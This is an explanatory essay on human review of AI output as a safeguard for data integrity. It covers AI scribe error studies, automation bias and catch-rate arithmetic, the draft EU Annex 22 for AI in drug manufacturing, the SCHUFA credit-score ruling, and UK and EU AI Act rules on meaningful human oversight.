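# Human review of AI outputs as a safeguard for data integrity

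## What human review of AI output is and what it protects

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system produces before it is entered in a record, used to make a decision or added to a model's training data. Hospitals, lenders, public agencies and software companies use it, and European law provides for it in some automated decisions. AI systems make mistakes, and a reviewer who knows the subject should be able to catch them.

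A doctor's approval of an AI-drafted note can affect both the patient's later treatment and the training of future models. Software known as an AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note. The doctor reads the draft, edits it and signs it, and the note enters the patient's record. Months later, another doctor uses that record to decide on treatment, perhaps with a summary from another model. The scribe's maker may also train the next version on the draft and the doctor's edits.

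Errors enter at the first step fairly often. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of the drafts. Of the graded drafts, 18% lacked something the physician would have included and 11.5% contained invented material. Nineteen (5.3%) had an error that could do serious harm if left in, such as a wrong dose or a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it. The physicians were volunteers grading their own visits, so the percentages are rough. Of the 960 notes with editing data, 143 (14.9%) were left unchanged. This does not necessarily mean that physicians failed to check them, because two-thirds of the graded drafts had no fault worth scoring and even a careful reader would leave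 many notes alone.

Reviewers also differ widely in how often they correct AI output. *Ambient AI in primary care* found that, of 141 British general practitioners who used ambient AI tools, 41% corrected nearly every document and 16% corrected a tenth or fewer.

### What counts as review

The doctor in this chain is a human in the loop, because the note takes no effect until the doctor approves, corrects or rejects it. A human on the loop monitors outputs that take effect without approval, and can step in. Usage varies, and *Human Agency and Oversight* defines human-in-the-loop as the capability to intervene in every decision. This is weaker than a duty to approve each one, because the capability stops no errors if nobody uses it.

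A meaningful review also takes more than approval. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a means of overriding the system, the information to judge its output, the freedom to act on that judgement, and intentions that fit the role. A review is therefore meaningful when the reviewer has the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome, and uses them.

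Reviewers can fail to meet either half of that definition. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare data to find overpayments, staff had the power to stop a wrong debt notice. Many processed the notices without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume.

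### Data integrity

Medicines regulators have a name for what the reviewer is protecting. Under MHRA's *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), the UK regulator's guidance for laboratories, clinical trials and drug manufacturing, data integrity is the degree to which data are complete, consistent, accurate, trustworthy and reliable, and remain so throughout their life. Inspectors use the acronym ALCOA, which UNC's clinical research glossary traces to a talk with Stan Woollen of the US Food and Drug Administration. Its letters stand for five properties:

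- **Attributable:** the record shows who produced it.
- **Legible:** people can read it, and it is permanent.
- **Contemporaneous:** somebody recorded the event when it happened.
- **Original:** it is the first capture of the information or a certified true copy.
- **Accurate:** it is free from error.

A longer version, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. The MHRA expects the same of companies whichever acronym they use.

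Software can do most of this work for an AI-drafted note. It can stamp the time, keep the first draft and log every change with a name and a reason. Accuracy is harder to ensure because a person has to compare the note with what happened. A note with the wrong dose can still have a valid signature and a complete audit trail. The MHRA warns that data integrity controls do not guarantee data quality.

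The same guidance requires reviewers to sign and date a statement of whether they found any issues. Corrections must leave the original visible. For AI output, that would mean keeping the model's draft alongside the approved version, so that others can later tell which errors the model made and which the reviewer fixed.

### One wrong record, many wrong records, and drift

A single wrong record can harm whoever depends on it. A patient whose note lists the wrong dose may take that dose, and one attentive reviewer can prevent this.

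A pattern of wrong records is harder for a reviewer to see, because each record may look acceptable on its own. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) constructed such a case from 300 hospital admissions. One model added to each record a hedged mention of a diagnosis that the record did not contain, and other models then summarised the hospital stay. The main summarising model carried the addition into its summary in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Standard quality scores showed no detectable change.

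A clinician who checked 24 pairs of summaries thought that only 14 of the additions were unsupported diagnoses. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and five of the seven seemed likely to cause needless tests or a change in treatment. The numbers are small and the insertions were artificial, but they show why reading one summary at a time may not be enough, because an extra "possible" diagnosis looks like ordinary medical caution until somebody counts how often it appears.

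Self-learning drift is a model's gradual departure from the truth when its developers update it on data that its own outputs have shaped. Its speed depends on the kind of model. A static model's parameters stay fixed during use and change only through a controlled, tested update. A continuously learning model adjusts its parameters as new data arrive, so an error that a reviewer approves one day can influence the next day's drafts with no test in between. Draft European rules for drug manufacturing would keep such models out of critical uses. A static model can also drift if its developer trains the next version on notes that the current one drafted, but this happens more slowly, and someone can test the new version and reject it.

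Drift in the input data is a separate problem. When a hospital starts to admit older patients or buys a different scanner, a model makes more mistakes even though its parameters haven't changed. AI-written text can also cause this kind of drift. Liu and colleagues filled half of each record with AI summaries of earlier notes, without retraining any model. Accuracy ratings of the main model's output were 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when the records were padded with the same length of copied human text. Having an AI reword human notes made no measurable difference to the similarity between the model's summary and the doctor's, so the problem came from the content of the AI summaries. The effect was modest, about half the variation between repeated runs on one record.

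Retraining on such material causes self-learning drift and, at the extreme, what researchers call model collapse. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), models trained on unverified AI-generated medical data lost rare but critical findings such as pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). Physicians judged the resulting documentation clinically useless after two generations.

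A doctor's approval may not make a note safe to train on. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial scribe and estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's inputs did not support. Such additions can be true, since the doctor may have seen a lab result or spoken to a colleague. But a model that trains on the edited note learns to write down lab results it has never received.

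The team then tested this on hospital summaries with simulated edits. Training on the raw edits brought the drafts closer to what clinicians write but also increased the drafts' unsupported content. Filtering out edits that were unsupported or reflected personal taste kept much of the improvement while largely avoiding that increase. So a reviewer can serve the patient well and still pass on a bad training example. The verifier, the person or machine that accepts items for training, has to judge whether each item is suitable for training.

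### How much error gets through

A little arithmetic shows what a reviewer contributes. Let e be the model error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before review. Let φ be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer accepts, and ψ the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. The catch rate is 1 − ψ. Out of everything the model produces, a share eψ is wrong and gets accepted, and a share (1 − e)φ is correct and gets accepted. The residual error, meaning the share of accepted outputs that are still wrong, is therefore

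residual error = eψ / (eψ + (1 − e)φ)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are wrong and a reviewer accepts 95% of the correct ones, or 855 of 900. If the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong records, 40 are still accepted, and the error rate among the 895 accepted records is about 4.5%. If the reviewer catches only 20%, 80 are accepted, and the error rate among the 935 accepted records is about 8.6%, compared with 10% without review. In the second case, the reviewer reads 1,000 records and sends back 65, of which 45 were correct, to lower the error rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. To lower it to 1%, a reviewer would have to catch just over 91% of the wrong records.

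The formula assumes that rejected records are discarded. If the reviewer instead repairs them all perfectly, the two figures become 4% and 8%. Under the formula, only the ratio of ψ to φ matters for a given e. Someone who rejects a tenth of the records at random has ψ = φ and leaves the error rate unchanged. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists both the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as measures, but the second calls for caution because a reviewer who overrides often may still be useless.

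An organisation needs to know the catch rate, but ordinary logs do not contain it because an error the reviewer missed looks like a correct record. To measure it, the organisation has to re-examine a sample or plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the items under review. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that Biro and colleagues used seeded errors in 2025, giving 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts entirely unedited, and 13 to 15 physicians dealt with the errors insufficiently. If that count applies to each error, the catch rate was 25% to 35%. The simulation was small, but its catch rate is closer to that of the worse of the two reviewers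 above.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system flagged nothing (an error of omission). Signing one of the Davis drafts would have been an error of commission, because it contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had never proposed. Another draft left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. Nothing on the page shows that this is missing, so the doctor has to remember the visit to notice it.

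Errors are also harder to catch when they look plausible. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a transcript in which the drug pantoprazole became *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", an error hardly any reviewer would approve. It also describes a more plausible error, the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had described a history of cancer. Experience offers limited protection against such errors. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, and their accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

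Human review also depends on sustained attention. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied process control, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people with the tasks they do worst. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including monitoring the machine. Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators' skills also decay without practice, so they are least prepared when they have to take over.

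Reading a medical note is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply, but the general difficulty of staying vigilant does. The EDPS reasonably holds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production. But a system that rarely needs intervention gives its reviewer very little to find. Suppose the model in the example improves until only 10 records in 1,000 are wrong, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. Residual error is then about 0.8%, far better than before, but almost all of the improvement comes from the model, and the organisation is paying for a review that catches only 2 of the 10 wrong records.

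Bainbridge's further argument is harder to answer with rest breaks or training. Companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. A person cannot follow the computer's reasoning at the computer's speed, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear why it should prevail when the two disagree. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." This seems right when the reviewer has only the information that the machine has, as when an official receives a risk score and the same file from which the model computed it. It is less convincing for the doctor with the draft note, who was in the room and may remember things that the scribe missed.

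## Draft European rules for AI in drug manufacturing

Medicine factories rely on people for some tasks that people do imperfectly, such as looking for specks in vials of injectable drugs, and test those people regularly. European regulators have proposed treating the checking of AI output in much the same way. Their proposal is a draft annex to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines, which inspectors apply to companies that make medicines for the European market. The *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) traces the draft to a revision of Annex 11, the existing rules on computerised systems, during which the agency's inspectors' group decided that AI needed its own annex. The European Commission put the draft out for consultation from July to October 2025.

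The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, is six pages long. PIC/S (the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme), a network of inspectorates from inside and outside the EU, worked on the text with EMA. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from IFPMA, the global trade body for research-based drug companies, points out that EU annexes count as regulation and that other countries may adopt this one through PIC/S. Manufacturers elsewhere that export to the EU would have to follow it even if their own countries did not adopt it.

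### Which models the draft allows

The draft covers "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity (the ALCOA properties). A model that accepts or rejects finished vials is an obvious example. A model that fills in batch records could also count as critical because it affects data integrity, even though it doesn't make or inspect the product.

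For these applications, the draft allows only models that do not keep learning (static) and that give identical outputs for identical inputs (deterministic). It says that all other models, as well as generative AI and large language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use generative models for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output suits its purpose, an arrangement the draft calls human-in-the-loop.

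The drafters list these exclusions without arguing for them, but the reasons are fairly easy to infer from how drug companies validate equipment. The consultant Drapeau (2026) explains in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that validation depends on continuity. Test results from January are useful in March only if the system is still close enough to the one the company tested. A continuously learning model breaks this continuity because it is designed to keep changing. Test results for a probabilistic model are a weaker guide to its later performance, since a correct answer in the test does not guarantee a correct answer when the same input comes up again.

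The case against probabilistic models is the weaker of the two. Drug companies already validate processes that vary, including tests that use living cells, by measuring the variation and setting limits on it. They could do the same with a model by running each test case many times. Determinism also solves less than it seems to. A user can set a language model to pick the likeliest next word every time, which removes most of the variation between runs, and the model will still be hard to validate for reasons that Drapeau sets out:

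- The manufacturer cannot show that its test cases were absent from the model's training data.
- When someone asks the model to explain an answer, the explanation is more generated text and may not describe how the model reached the answer.
- The probabilities that the model assigns to words do not measure whether a statement is true.
- A vendor who hosts the model can change it without the manufacturer noticing.

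All four apply to a hosted language model whether or not its output varies. The deterministic test is therefore a rough proxy. It excludes the models that are hardest to validate, but also any probabilistic model whose error rate a company has measured well.

### What the draft requires of people

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 cover the human in the loop and apply where a model gives input to an operator's decision and the company has reduced its testing of the model. Under 3.3, the company should include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under 10.5, it should keep records of the review. Depending on how critical the process is and how far the company has tested the model, a person may have to review or test every output according to a procedure.

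In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes this as a trade in which the company may test the model less but the reviewer becomes a documented and monitored part of the process. The formula for residual error gives an idea of what this demands of the reviewer. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the outputs were wrong, the reviewer had to catch 91% of the errors to reduce the residual error to 1%. If thorough testing has shown that the model errs only 2% of the time, the reviewer needs to catch 53% to reach the same level, which is still more than the physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues seem to have caught.

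The draft contains no figures of this kind, so a company cannot tell how much testing it may drop or how reliable a reviewer must be to make up the difference. Human review also cannot make up for reduced testing of generative models in critical work, because the draft excludes those models however many people check their output. Drapeau argues that clauses 3.3 and 10.5 already contain the answer for generative AI, which is to have a qualified person at the decision point. The final rules may take that approach, but the drafters could have allowed generative models under full human review and did not.

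Visual inspection is one example of how a manual process can be monitored. Human inspectors miss defects, and the same inspector does better at some times than at others. According to *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)*, a post by Klimas on an industry society's blog, manufacturers therefore assemble a challenge set of containers, have people inspect it repeatedly, and calculate the probability that each container is rejected. Inspectors have to qualify on such a set and requalify periodically. Reviewers of AI output could similarly be tested on a set of outputs with seeded errors, to measure the share of errors they catch.

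Clause 3.3 does not explicitly require companies to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. It refers to "consistent" performance, which could describe a reviewer who approves everything. A company could log approval rates and reading times for years, report that they were stable, and never find out whether its reviewers notice mistakes. The clause's comparison with other manual processes suggests that companies should measure accuracy, and an inspector might insist on it, but the final text would be stronger if it named the catch rate. Bhandari considers it harder to show that a person reviews consistently than to test software, because most teams have far less practice at it.

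Under Clause 4.3, the acceptance criteria for a model should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the company has to measure that performance. Most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they are automating, according to Drapeau. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering objects in its consultation response (ISPE, 2025) that AI may change a process so much that a direct comparison becomes impossible. This will sometimes be true, but for many tasks a company could give the same past cases to its staff and to the model, and have a panel of experts decide the right answers.

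The clause also applies only to the model, but the result of a human-in-the-loop process depends on the model and the reviewer together. Drapeau suggests borrowing from how companies test sterile filling. In an aseptic process simulation, operators carry out the whole procedure with a growth medium in place of the drug, and the room, equipment and people pass or fail together. Similarly, a reviewer would qualify for one task on one version of one system, and the company would reassess the qualification whenever any of these changed. This seems to suit AI review better than a general training certificate, although frequent vendor updates would make it expensive.

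Test results are only as reliable as the labels the company scores them against. Under clause 5.3, a company should therefore have a process that makes the labels on test data correct to a very high degree, for instance independent verification by several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. Clause 5.6 discourages the use of generative AI to produce test data or labels. For a busy company, the easiest source of labels is its own archive of AI outputs that reviewers have approved. If the reviewers approved the model's mistakes, the archive contains them as correct answers, and a new version that repeats them will score well. Self-learning drift can then get past a controlled update, because the test that should catch it contains the same errors as the training data.

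Under clause 9.2, a company should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a prediction when its confidence score is very low. The person who reviews the case then has no suggested answer to defer to, which removes one source of automation bias. The safeguard does not help with errors made at high confidence, which get an ordinary label and look like any other case in the queue.

Under clause 10.4, the company should regularly check whether the inputs still resemble those for which it tested the model, and define metrics for any drift. This check does not require anyone to judge the model's outputs. For example, if a model was trained on one kind of incident report and starts to receive another, the company can see the change in the reports themselves.

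### A fault that single approvals did not reveal

Bhandari advised a European drug company that had built an AI tool to classify deviations, which are departures from approved procedures or expected results. The tool read the incident description, asked the person who had reported it a few questions, and proposed a risk level and the content of a corrective and preventive action, which is a plan to fix the problem and prevent it from recurring. Every classification went to the quality team for approval, and each one looked reasonable.

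During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared the classifications by site and found that the tool had always rated deviations at one site medium or low. That site did packaging, but the developers had trained the tool on data from a site that made sterile products. The tool searched for words from its training data, such as "sterile", and when it did not find them it rated the event low, or medium at best. Some of those deviations should have been rated high. The client then tightened its change control to require a formal change and an assessment before the tool is used at a site on which it has not been trained.

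The quality team reviewed every output, as clause 10.5 calls for in the most demanding cases. They missed the fault because a medium rating for a packaging problem is not odd in itself. Suppose 15% of deviations at a typical site deserve a high rating. Any one deviation then has an 85% chance of deserving a medium or low rating, so a reviewer who sees such a rating has no reason to question it. If the ratings are sound, the chance that 20 deviations in a row include no high rating is about 4%, and for 60 in a row it is about 1 in 17,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how ratings that are each negligible evidence of a fault can together become overwhelming evidence within a few months.

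Even then, the count alone does not show why the ratings were low. A packaging site may really have fewer serious incidents than a sterile one, and somebody at the company had to look into the training data to find the reason.

Several other clauses might have exposed the problem before the packaging site began using the tool, and none of them depends on an alert reviewer. Under clause 3.2, a company may have to divide its inputs into subgroups, for example by geographical site, and clause 5.1 requires test data from every subgroup. Clause 10.1 requires the company to document any change to the process in which it uses a model and to evaluate whether the model needs retesting. The monitoring of inputs under clause 10.4 should have detected that the packaging site's reports used different words. The case is one consultant's account of one client, so it cannot show how common such faults are,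 but it does show that a company can follow the most demanding version of human review and still miss a fault that a table of ratings by site would reveal.

Reviewing trends finds errors that repeat in one direction but misses isolated ones, such as a single wrong specification, which only someone reading that record could catch. It is also slow. By the time the pattern at the packaging site was visible, the company had already handled some high-risk deviations as minor. Trend review also depends on good records, because nobody can compare the model's ratings across sites unless the system has kept them.

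### The dispute over generative AI

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes from a February meeting with industry associations (EMA, 2026). The associations asked for a more flexible approach, including the option of using generative AI in critical applications under a robust risk management framework. The regulators took no position and said they were still listening.

ISPE asked EMA to allow continuously learning, probabilistic and generative models in critical work where a company has evaluated them rigorously and can justify their use. It also objected to dividing all applications into critical and non-critical, because risk comes in degrees and existing international guidance sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality. The draft doesn't define "direct impact", so ISPE expects cautious companies to apply the rules more widely than the drafters intended.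 This criticism has merit, because the deviation tool advised people who then made the decision, and two competent inspectors could disagree about whether its impact was direct.

On clause 10.5, ISPE argued that reviewing every output may discourage companies from using machine learning at all. It pointed to automated monitors that flag anomalies for experts to review. The packaging case gives this some support, since people approved every output without finding the fault and a comparison of sites revealed it. But a monitor detects only what it was designed to measure, so one tracking overall accuracy at the sterile site would have missed the problem too. A company that stops reading individual outputs also loses its chance to catch isolated errors.

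In a paper, IFPMA called the draft very prescriptive and restrictive. It suggested that regulators could eventually accept models that update themselves if the company agrees in advance on performance criteria that each updated version must meet. Each update would then be tested before use, which would preserve most of the protection that the ban on continuous learning provides. IFPMA also acknowledged that automation bias can erode human oversight, and that it may be more common with generative models because their output seems human. It recommended training and qualifying reviewers and making the responsibility a firm part of their role, but training does little for a reviewer who sees one plausible item at a time.

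Klimas objects to the draft's exclusion of probabilistic AI because trained staff also do not always produce identical outcomes from identical inputs. Manufacturers manage that variation by qualifying people, monitoring them and intervening when performance declines. Klimas would qualify probabilistic AI in the same way, in addition to ordinary software validation, and compares the exclusion to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which limited early motor vehicles to 2 or 4 miles per hour.

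The analogy is a good argument for measuring performance instead of demanding identical outputs, but a weaker one for treating a model like another member of staff. Two inspectors at two sites have different blind spots, and a colleague may notice what one of them misses, whereas one model installed at ten sites has the same blind spots at all ten. Klimas accepts part of this, writing that unexpected behaviour in AI can be more abrupt and more systemic than in people, and would consider excluding irreversible decisions to release a batch from the scheme.

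Some manufacturers have started using AI before the rules are final. In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab. Drapeau reports that the company had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit. US law already made that unit responsible for approving such documents, so the agency could object without a rule specific to AI.

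EMA responded to the consultation with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to the event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the comments had suggested support for generative AI, and the drafting group wanted expert input on "guardrails", meaning controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. EMA asked how reliably guardrails deal with fabricated data, and what level and form of human oversight a company still needs once it has them. It also asked whether any critical decisions would remain too risky under every combination of guardrails and oversight.

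The first day of EMA's Annex 22 workshop was open, and on the second the drafting group reviewed the contributions in private. EMA had invited academics and other regulators as well as industry experts, but the *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional associations for all six topics, including human oversight. These speakers know how drug factories work, but their associations had asked for looser rules, and the drafters would need evidence from elsewhere on how often reviewers catch a generative model's mistakes.

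In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, said the drafters were considering basing the rules on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and on how a company can reduce the risks, instead of on whether the model is deterministic. A company could then propose a language model for critical work, with guardrails and a reviewer. Clause 3.3 would matter far more than in the draft, because the reviewer would be compensating for a model that the company cannot fully test.

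The timetable has slipped. In February 2026, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI gave the date as early 2027. In August, Drapeau found that the inspectors' work plan called for the group to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, which is compatible with publication a few months later. When Bhandari wrote on 4 November, the annex was still a consultation draft and still excluded generative AI from critical work.

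## The SCHUFA credit score and the legal test of meaningful review

Draft Annex 22 covers only medicines and has not taken effect, but the EU has had a rule on human involvement in decisions about people since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Because of the word "solely", Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. Organisations therefore have a reason to put someone's name on each decision, and courts and regulators have to determine whether that person took a real part in it.

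### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics, and passes the score to banks and other clients. SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman the court calls OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong.

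SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which sided with SCHUFA, and then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision.

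The CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The remaining condition was a significant effect on the person. Here the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". A score therefore falls under Article 22 when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judgment also uses the phrase "a determining role", which sounds stricter, but the court seems to have meant the same thing by both.

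The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the score would be mere preparation and the rule would not apply to SCHUFA. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the logic of the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not have the information.

The GDPR therefore prohibits this kind of scoring unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The prohibition applies even if no one complains. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception (CJEU press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023).

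A 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog found it less clear that a score is a decision, and noted that the CJEU settled the matter by relying on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. This makes the ruling narrower than it first appears. A lender whose staff often depart from the score might fall outside it, but the CJEU did not say how often they would have to do so.

### The employee who signs

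SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so the CJEU did not rule on an employee who approves the output of their own employer's model, but its reasoning carries over fairly easily to that situation. If a loan officer signs every refusal and a low score almost always leads to one, the signature has not changed the role of the score, and the bank would find it hard to argue that the officer made the decision.

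Such an officer may also be unable to find mistakes. Suppose OQ's file contained somebody else's unpaid bill. The score would be wrong, but even a conscientious officer who saw only the score, and not the entries behind it, could not detect or correct the error.

However, the frequency of agreement is a poor test by itself. Suppose 50 of 1,000 low scores are wrong. A perfect reviewer would uphold the other 950 refusals, or 95%, which is "almost all cases". A reviewer who never opens a file would uphold all 1,000. A reviewer who overturned 50 refusals at random would also uphold 95%, but would correct only two or three of the errors on average. Only the catch rate distinguishes all three reviewers, and the agreement rate becomes less informative as the model improves.

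European data protection authorities had already proposed a fuller test in their 2018 guidelines. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement, and someone who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An investigator can check reviewers' authority and training from documents, but has to look at how they handle cases to find out whether they consider the data.

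*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on the public sector from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), distinguishes two reasons why the test matters. Human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also a duty for organisations under data protection law. A review before the decision can remove the special protections for automated decisions, while a review afterwards is one of those protections. If regulators accepted a token reviewer before the decision, the applicant would lose the right to a proper review afterwards without having had one earlier.

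### The British version

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics) produced the decision. The CJEU similarly considered how strongly a lender draws on a score, although its SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts.

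The Act does not define "meaningful". The government may issue regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on whether there is meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case. It could use them to require more of reviewers, or to declare that fairly minimal review is enough.

Parliament also relaxed the rule, with effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

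More British reviewers may therefore see a case only after the decision, when somebody objects. This can work well for a refused loan, because the applicant knows about it and has a reason to complain, but it works badly for errors that people do not notice or that benefit them. A bank that learned its model's error rate from complaints would hear mostly about wrong refusals and very little about wrong approvals.

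The Act sets a much weaker standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Having an official who could step in but never does is enough to meet this standard.

For everyone else, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because it happens before there is a real decision to influence. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds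 that, for employers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, calls CV screening and candidate ranking textbook examples of automated decision-making. A recruiter who studies every CV on the shortlist can catch weak candidates the software let through, but has reviewed none of the rejections and so can't catch a strong candidate the software removed earlier.

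In its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the ICO reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR rule is about the decision. The EU's AI Act, its general law on AI, also regulates the system that the reviewer has to oversee. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include most of those used for hiring and for assessing whether people can repay loans. Companies that supply such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

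- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system, for instance with a stop button.

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An employer who buys a well-designed system but has an untrained clerk oversee it would therefore still break the law.

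Statutes rarely name a psychological bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. Article 14's wording seems weak to me in that it asks only for awareness of the bias. A supplier could put a warning in the manual and a slide in the training course, and an overseer who read both might still accept as many wrong outputs as before. A required catch rate would address this problem directly, but neither Article 14 nor draft Annex 22 sets one. Article 14 also warns only of relying too much on the system, although people can also reject correct advice.

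The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where a system recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

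How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If each would accept 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both accept 16%. But if the same lookalikes fool them both, the figure stays at 40%. Each may also relax because the other is checking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of risk in a hiring example with two designated overseers, where responsibility could become so diffuse that neither took it.

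Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a rejected applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

### What effective oversight would take

These laws list what overseers need but give little guidance on how to tell whether oversight works. Sterz and colleagues (2024) took the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from there set out four conditions, which the EDPS adopted: causal power (the means to override the system), access to knowledge, self-control (which exhaustion or pressure may undermine) and fitting intentions.

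They argued that someone who meets the first three is morally responsible for the outcome. The list is therefore useful in disputes about blame. A bank that gives its loan officer a score without the file has denied the officer access to knowledge, and would be wrong to blame the officer for missing a false entry.

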